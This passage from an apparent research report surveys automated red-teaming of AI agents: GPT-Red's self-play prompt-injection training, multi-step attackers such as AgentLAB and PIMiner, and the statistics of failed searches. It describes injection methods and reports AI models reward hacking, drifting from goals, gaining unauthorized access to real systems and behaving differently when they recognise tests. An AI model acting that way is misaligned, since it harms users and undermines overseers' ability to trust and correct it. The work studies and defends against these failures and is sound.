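GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, extends this approach. Wallace and colleagues built it by training GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red has a tool that tests a proposed attack on the target and returns the results. It can also write and run programs, for example to generate many variants of a text.

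The training method is self-play. The attacker earns a reward when its attack succeeds, while the targets, which train at the same time, earn theirs by resisting attacks and finishing the user's task. Each round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a target, a harmful goal and a place for the attack.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the target and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack, with a reward of zero, if it changes anything that a real attacker couldn't control.
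4. The target continues its task with the attack in place, and the program scores the result.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Self-play addresses rare success because the targets become harder to attack as the attacker improves. It works like a curriculum of fixed targets, but nobody has to choose their order. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the target learned to resist one method and recovered when the attacker found another.

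Using many targets also kept the attacker's methods varied. With a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many of the attacks didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the automated attacker of that name with human testers in scenarios rebuilt from a public prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human testers. The ability to query the target probably explains part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which had not been trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and it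 did much better once it could query. GPT-Red did better still with the same access, so training also helped.

A second comparison gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Both could choose which task to attack and carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

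OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live system, an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description and a simulation of the agent, developed attacks in the simulation, and then used them on the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and canceling another customer's order. The trial shows that an attack developed in a close simulation can work on the real system. It is weaker evidence about long episodes, since each goal takes only a few actions.

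GPT-Red does much worse against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on its attacks. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4 percent of its attempts succeeded.

### What GPT-Red does not have to find

GPT-Red changes a single tool result or a small set of files, usually at a point that the training program has chosen in advance. Its search problem is therefore much smaller than that of an attacker who has to work out which of a hundred steps is vulnerable, or coordinate changes at several of them.

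The target then resumes from that point, so the earlier steps don't have to be rerun and add no randomness. If the training program placed the attack in a tool result at step 30 of the office example, only five steps would separate it from the payment at step 35.

Resuming there also guarantees that the target reads the text. An outsider who plants a document has no such guarantee, so the attack's overall success rate is

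P(success) = P(target reads the text) × P(success | target reads the text)

If the target opens the document in a quarter of episodes and the attack then works 40 percent of the time, the overall success rate is 10 percent. A test that starts at the planted text measures only the 40 percent. That is the right figure for judging how well a model resists injections, but it overstates the risk to a user whose agent rarely opens the document.

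GPT-Red often also has access to the probabilities of the tokens in the target's response. These can reveal near misses, which a success-or-failure score records only as failures. If the first word of a refusal had a probability of 0.6, a small change to the attack might be enough, while 0.999 suggests trying something else.

In the examples Wallace and colleagues print, the harm is typically a single tool call or a passage in the target's final answer. They don't break down their main results by the number of steps between the attack and the harm, so those results don't show whether GPT-Red's success rate falls as that number grows. They also report that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns, which make credit assignment hard for an attacker.

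### Planning and memory instead of training

Other attackers spread their work over several steps without training a model. AgentLAB, the February 2026 benchmark from Jiang and colleagues, has 644 test cases in 28 environments. In its attacks, one language model makes the plan, a second writes each message or planted text in response to what the target has done so far, and a third judges whether the attack has succeeded.

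*AgentDoG2* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that relies more on planning. Before the episode starts, the attacker looks for steps whose results will affect later decisions, such as a calendar check that determines when a meeting can take place. It drafts a plan around those steps and adapts it as the target works. If the attempt fails, it compares the actual results with the predicted results and revises the plan. The resulting benchmark, ManipulationArena, has 888 stored plans based on 30 tasks.

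*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) introduced PIMiner, an attacker that uses one planted text at a time but stores what it has learned in a library of written strategies. Each strategy has notes on where it works and where it fails. For each new case, a language model picks up to three strategies, and the attacker then has ten attempts to refine its text.

The table shows how these attackers did against some of the more robust targets:

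| Attacker | Target | Success rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLAB | GPT-5.1 | 60% | At most 5 to 20 attack turns |
| AgentLAB | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | At most 5 to 20 attack turns |
| AgentDoG2 | GPT-6.1-Sol | 54% | 24 target turns on average |
| AgentDoG2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 47% | 24 target turns on average |
| PIMiner, on AgentDojo | GPT-5.1 | 53% (ASR@10) | About 3.5 tool calls on average |
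| PIMiner, on AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% (ASR@10) | About 3.5 tool calls on average |
| PIMiner, on AgentDojo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% (ASR@10) | About 3.5 tool calls on average |

The AgentLAB rates are averages over five types of attack, and the AgentDojo length comes from Liu and colleagues. That length is far below the 18 tool calls of AgentDojo's longest user tasks, so most results on that benchmark, including PIMiner's, come from fairly short episodes. The rows also differ in their tasks, scoring and number of attempts, so they don't show which attacker is strongest or how length affects success.

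Acting repeatedly can make success much less rare. Suppose again that the forbidden payment depends on five events, each with a 30 percent chance. An attacker that plants one text succeeds 0.24 percent of the time. If it could see whether each event had happened and try up to three times to bring it about, it would succeed with probability

(1 − 0.7³)⁵ ≈ 12 percent

or about 50 times as often, using at most 15 interventions. This assumes that a failed try doesn't end the episode or make the target more suspicious.

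AgentLAB's results are consistent with this. On GPT-5.1, planting several linked texts instead of one raised the success rate from 2.1 to 21.5 percent. But the single text was a fixed template, so the gain combines the effects of planning, adaptation and extra turns. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, both methods scored zero. Jiang and colleagues also found that allowing more turns helped more than allowing more rounds of rewriting. Some increase was to be expected, because an attack that succeeds within five turns also counts when the limit is ten.

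The kind of attack mattered at least as much as the number of turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt to inject a task through tool results, but 73 percent of attacks succeeded when a malicious user split a harmful task into requests that each looked harmless. The planner makes such attacks easier to search for by turning one distant goal into a list of tool calls that the attacker can check off one at a time.

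Liu and colleagues also ran AgentLAB on the newer agents. It succeeded 26 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5.5 and 36 percent against GPT-6.1-Sol, well below the rates on ManipulationArena. They attribute the gap to their own attacks being less overt. Selection may also contribute, because they kept only plans from attack runs that had passed validation. Their success rates therefore measure how well proven plans work on new agents, and a fresh search would probably succeed less often.

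Wang and colleagues measured how much memory helps PIMiner by comparing the full system with a version that remembered only its attempts on the current case. The full system's strategy library and notes from related cases together raised ASR@10 by 18 to 20 percentage points, averaged over four targets that PIMiner had not trained on. Selecting a few strategies for each case, instead of loading the whole library, cut one attacker model's input by 43 percent and another's by 61 percent. The success rate fell by about 1 point with the first model and rose by 7.5 points with the second.

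This memory can partly replace reinforcement learning. On AgentDojo, PIMiner scored 53 percent against GPT-5-nano, compared with 38 percent for PISmith, the trained attacker described earlier. Against GPT-4.1-nano, which PIMiner had never attacked, it scored 63 percent and PISmith scored 81 percent. The comparison is rough, because PIMiner's figures come from only 30 test cases and PISmith's come from its own paper. Building the library cost about $20 in queries to targets, excluding the attacker model, which ran on a subscription. Reinforcement learning typically takes about 10,000 queries, which Wang and colleagues estimate could cost over $100 with a target like GPT-5.

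Even so, PIMiner almost always failed against Claude Opus 4.5. It succeeded in one of 30 cases on AgentDojo (3 percent) and one of 21 on a second benchmark (4.8 percent).

### Effects that surface dozens of steps later

None of these results shows directly whether a planted change can still cause harm after a long stretch of other work. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. They built 10,513 simulated tasks with a median length of 97 tool calls and tested 15 agent programs with five models each. Their attacker can change anything the target reads or uses, including files, tools, memory and plans, but not the user's task or the definition of harm. After each episode, the attacker uses the score to choose its next changes.

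Across all the combinations, the attacker succeeded in 85 percent of cases. The rate was 59 percent for agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and 88.5 percent for those built on GPT-5.5. In 10,000 trajectories that ended in harm, the first unsafe action came a median of 37 actions after the target first read something the attacker had changed, so an early change can have an effect much later. But these trajectories include only attacks that worked, so they don't show how often a change loses its influence before causing harm.

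Chen, Wang and colleagues also measured what each part of the search contributed, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the target's model. The full method succeeded 94.7 percent of the time. It divides each improvement in the score among the changes that may have produced it, and removing this form of credit assignment lowered the success rate by only 2.6 points. Preventing the attacker from reusing its best earlier attacks lowered the rate by 3.9 points, and letting it change only the target's instructions lowered the rate by 13.1 points. Freedom to change more of the environment mattered much more than careful credit assignment, at least against a target that was already easy to attack.

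That freedom also makes the success rate harder to interpret. In some attacks, a tool keeps its name and description but does something different or sends data to a different place. The target may have no way of noticing the change, and an outsider could rarely make it. Developers can use such a test to learn what would happen if a tool were compromised, but the failure may be weak evidence about the model's judgment.

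### Which device helps with which obstacle?

The attackers' main devices match up with the five obstacles as follows:

| Obstacle | Device | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that cannot be differentiated | Score whole episodes, or have a language model revise the attack | Many runs of the target |
| Randomness | Resume from a preset point and allow several attempts | Results depend on the chosen starting point and the number of attempts |
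| Rare success | Train the targets alongside the attacker, or divide the goal into smaller actions | Targets can become too robust, and some goals don't divide |
| Credit assignment | Plant one text, or judge progress after every turn | One text can't correct itself, and judges make mistakes |
| Limited context | Keep short notes and load only the relevant ones | Notes can omit the detail that matters |

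Of all the obstacles, these attackers do the least to overcome randomness. Mostly they change the goal so that randomness matters less. PIMiner counts a case as a success if any of ten attempts works, and OpenART's attacker maximizes its best score over a fixed number of rounds, so neither has to rank similar texts by their true success rates.

Many of these techniques also require access that usually only a developer has, such as the ability to restart a target mid-episode, read its hidden reasoning or train it to resist attacks. Planning and written memory need much less access. At test time, PIMiner receives only the target's final output and whether the attack succeeded, although it builds its library from step-by-step observations of its training targets.

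### Can these methods find failures that need no attack?

An agent can also go wrong during long tasks when no one is trying to mislead it. It may keep working after the task is finished, go beyond what the user allowed, or report success when a step has failed. Liu and colleagues include such failures in their classification of risks as "loss of control", but their automated attacker searches only for ways to manipulate the target.

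Drift is harder to search for because there is no planted text to improve. The optimizer has to vary the task, the environment or the earlier history, while keeping them ordinary enough that any failure would also matter in normal use. There may also be no single forbidden action to check for, since drift can consist of many small departures from what the user wanted.

Giving an attacker more turns seems to expose some gradual failures. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested the same 180 scenarios with limits of four and ten turns. With the higher limit, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3 to 49.4 percent overall, and from 62.9 to 80.0 percent in the category for errors that build up over many steps. But an adaptive attacker was talking to the target throughout, so these results aren't evidence about drift in ordinary work.

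Automated auditors come closer to getting round these obstacles. Petri is a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the environment, while another judges how the target behaves. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used it to test coding agents in audits of up to 60 turns. One behavior they looked for, reward hacking, requires no injection. It occurs when an agent given an impossible coding task uses a workaround instead of admitting that it can't do it.

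The results depended heavily on what the auditor had to read. In two of the four pairings of auditor and target, reward hacking was common enough for a decrease to show. Average scores in those pairings fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 on a ten-point scale when the auditor could browse a real codebase for inspiration. When it could read records of the target's behavior on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase remained when Slater and colleagues replaced the records with the benchmark's abstract. The auditor seems to have benefited mainly from a clearer idea of what kind of scenario to build, and less from knowledge of this particular target.

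Rare success is a problem here too. In pilot tests, Slater and colleagues also looked for more complex behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, but dropped them from the main study because they almost never appeared. Self-play is not an obvious fix, because an auditor rewarded for producing failures may learn to build scenarios that practically force them.

An attacker can also start the target partway through an episode that has already begun to go wrong. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses a simulated stock-trading task in which an agent has to maximize profits for a hedge fund. Most recent models kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. Starting partway through makes drift much easier to observe, but it doesn't measure how often a strong agent would start to drift on its own.

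## What does a failed search show about the target?

Suppose a tester runs an optimizer against the office agent for a week, and none of the documents it writes leads to the forbidden payment. The search could have failed because no document would work, or because the optimizer is too weak to find one that does. The more likely the optimizer was to find a working document if one existed, the stronger the evidence that the agent will not make the payment.

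### What clean random episodes prove

With random testing, a clean record has a precise meaning. If the agent fails in a share p of episodes, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean episodes, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. At five minutes each, those episodes take 25 hours. A bound of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 clean episodes, which would take almost three years to run one after another.

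The bound holds only for the kind of episode the tester sampled. If 30 of the 300 episodes were long tasks, the bound for long tasks is about 10 percent, and if none were, there is no bound for long tasks. Running ten tasks 30 times each also gives little evidence about an eleventh.

Attackers cause a bigger problem because they choose the document. Suppose one ordinary document in a million contains wording that triggers the payment 40 percent of the time, and the others never trigger it. The average failure rate is four in ten million, so even 300,000 random episodes would probably include no failures. An attacker who finds the wording still succeeds 40 percent of the time. A security claim requires a bound on the highest J(x) anyone could reach, but random testing only bounds the average of J(x) over ordinary documents.

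### Why a failed optimizer gives no such bound

An optimizer looks for the highest value, but it chooses each attempt based on the scores of earlier ones rather than at random. A search can therefore spend a week on variations of one bad idea.

The 3/n bound does apply if a tester freezes a trained attacker model and samples fresh texts from it, but only to that attacker. In *Climbing the Hill*, one attacker failed 1,800 times against GPT-5.6-Terra, which puts its success rate below 0.17 percent if we treat the attempts as independent. One more stage of training raised the rate to more than ten times that bound.

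Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let v be the tester's initial probability that a working attack exists, and d the probability that the optimizer finds one if it does. After a failed search, the probability that an attack exists is

v(1 − d) / (1 − vd)

If a target has a 50 percent chance of being vulnerable and a search would find an existing vulnerability 90 percent of the time, a failed search lowers the chance that the target is vulnerable to 9 percent. If the search would find it only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 47 percent. The search's detection rate can't be worked out from the number of failed attempts, and it can be close to zero even for a very vulnerable target. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, direct training scored 0 percent, but an attacker trained through a curriculum later reached 93.8 percent.

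### Defenses that had passed weaker tests

The best-known case of this mistake involves 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, mostly with success. Against one of them, Meta-SecAlign, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, while an adapted search succeeded 96 percent of the time.

Knowing how a defense works also helped the search. MELON, one of the 12 defenses, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of this design and 95 percent with full knowledge.

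Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks unreliable, but one succeeded 96 percent of the time against a jailbreak defense, compared with 98 percent for reinforcement learning. These results therefore don't show that gradient attacks are always the weakest.

The paper's own search succeeded 69 percent of the time on a selected subset of defenses and scenarios, while human red-teamers collectively succeeded every time, so each failed search in that subset missed an attack that people could find. The comparison favors the humans somewhat, because it pits one method against the combined efforts of a large competition, but real attackers can also be numerous. The paper concludes that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

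### Two optimizers on the same target

Running a second, different optimizer is a simple way to find out whether the first one missed something. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested a new defense with TAP and with a genetic search of the kind that Nasr and colleagues used. Each search had about 250 attempts per task pair and stopped at its first success. The table gives the share of 40 AgentDojo task pairs on which each one succeeded:

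| Target | Defense | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Built-in training only | 50% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The genetic search succeeded more often than TAP in every row, usually about twice as often. On Llama with the PIPETTE defense, a tester who used only TAP would have reported no successes, but the genetic search broke one of the 40 pairs.

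The rows without an added defense are a useful check on the searches. TAP broke only three pairs on the undefended Llama model, so its failure to break any on the defended version is weak evidence that the defense worked. The fall from 92.5 to 10 percent on gpt-oss-20b is much stronger evidence, because the same search broke almost every pair when the model had no added defense.

Even so, these low rates do not show how robust the defense is. The attacker model had only four billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. On Meta-SecAlign, the genetic search reached 12.5 percent, far below the 96 percent that Nasr and colleagues reported. Differences in targets and tasks may explain part of that gap. The undefended Llama model completed only 40 percent of ordinary user tasks, so some attacks probably failed because the target couldn't carry them out.

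If two optimizers both find some attacks, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one breaks 20 task pairs, the other breaks 30, and 15 pairs are in both sets. The first optimizer found half of the second one's pairs, so it may have found about half of all the vulnerable pairs:

20 × 30 / 15 = 40

Together the two searches found 35 cases, which leaves an estimated five unfound. The estimate assumes that the searches succeed independently, but in practice both tend to find the easy cases, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If neither search finds anything, the method gives no estimate.

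### Many attempts, few ideas

A trained attacker can make thousands of attempts and still test few distinct strategies, because its output often narrows to variations on one that worked. Researchers call this mode collapse.

Mode collapse makes the number of attempts misleading. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 texts that use only five strategies, and texts that share a strategy always succeed or fail together. If all 1,000 fail, the tester has in effect run five tests. Even if the five strategies were random draws, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of strategies that work would be 45 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for 1,000 independent tests.

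He and colleagues measured this in PISmith and RL-Hammer, two of the trained attackers described earlier. They had a language model describe how each successful text redirected the target, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They then reduced the descriptions to a small dictionary of recurring strategies, and a language model graded from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explained a separate set of attacks. If an attacker kept discovering new strategies, its score should have risen during training.

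RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 against Qwen3-4B and 0.35 against Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first two of nine intervals. Both methods reward variety, but the rewards respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's attacker could earn them by adding irrelevant text, and PISmith reduces its entropy bonus once the attacker starts to succeed. The scores depend on a language model's grading and one set of comparison attacks, so they are better for comparing attackers than for measuring how much of the strategy space each one covers.

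He and colleagues trained targets to resist the attacks that each method had found. With Qwen3-4B as the target, PISmith found successful attacks for 69 percent of 560 training task pairs and RL-Hammer for 33 percent. Yet when the target was trained on PISmith's attacks with reinforcement learning, the strongest of three new attacks succeeded on 47.5 percent of test pairs, compared with 27.5 percent after the same training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Training on PISmith's attacks also left the target less robust than training on RL-Hammer's in two of the other three combinations of model and training method. Those differences were only one or two of 40 test pairs, so most of the evidence comes from the first case.

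PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for successful texts that its dictionary of earlier strategies can't explain:

extra reward = (1 if the attack succeeded, otherwise 0) × (1 − dictionary score)

The method scored about 0.60 on the comparison attacks with Qwen3-4B and 0.77 with Llama. Training on its attacks produced the most robust target in all four combinations, with worst-case attack success rates between 2.5 and 20 percent. Its training sets were also the largest, so strategy coverage may not explain the whole improvement.

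The extra reward is zero whenever an attack fails, so it can't guide a search that hasn't yet succeeded. But a tester could apply the same analysis to the failed texts to see whether 10,000 attempts contained five ideas or 500.

### Planting a failure for the optimizer to find

A developer can estimate d most directly by giving the optimizer a target with a known weakness. They could modify a copy of the office agent so that a certain kind of request in the shared document leads to the forbidden payment, then run the optimizer without revealing the trigger. They could also vary the number of steps between the document and the payment to see how the optimizer's skill depends on depth.

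Suppose the optimizer finds 18 of 20 planted failures when the payment comes five steps after the document, but only 2 of 20 when it comes 29 steps after. The estimates of d are then roughly 90 percent and 10 percent. If the optimizer goes on to find nothing in the real agent, that result tells the tester a good deal about whether the agent is vulnerable to short attacks, but almost nothing about long ones.

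The same experiment can show whether a larger budget would help. If the number of planted failures found is still rising when the episodes run out, a failed search on the real target may only have stopped too early. If the number leveled off long before then, the optimizer probably needs a different method. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense is not secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day, so a search that stops well short of that budget doesn't settle whether the target is secure.

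Planted failures may be easier or harder to find than real ones. A planted failure that only one exact phrase triggers gives the optimizer no sign that it is getting close, whereas many wordings may partly exploit a natural weakness. A developer would therefore want to plant several kinds of failure.

Anthropic ran a similar search of its own records, looking for past incidents rather than new inputs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search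 found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a search that detects only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four incidents were also similar. They all came from tests built by the same partner, in which a setup error had left Claude connected to the internet. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the chance of finding a different kind of incident.

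### A safety claim that rests partly on search

Developers also rely on failed searches when they argue that a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how the company trained these models, and an assessment of their behavior.

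Each of these supports a weaker claim, that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether they would miss the same problems. If each had a 30 percent chance of missing a serious problem, independently of the others, the chance that all four would miss it would be less than 1 percent, but if a single cause would make all four miss it, the chance would stay at 30 percent.

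In October, METR, an organization that evaluates AI risks, assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

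METR did not trust that d in the formula above was high, so the absence of alarming findings could not give the argument much support. Limited capabilities can support a safety claim even when the search is weak, but that support may disappear with a stronger model. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies among the limitations of its assessment.

METR's judgment has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change during its review.

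Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, even a large random sample of test episodes comes from the wrong distribution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of the internal activity of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the model's audit transcripts, the analysis linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.
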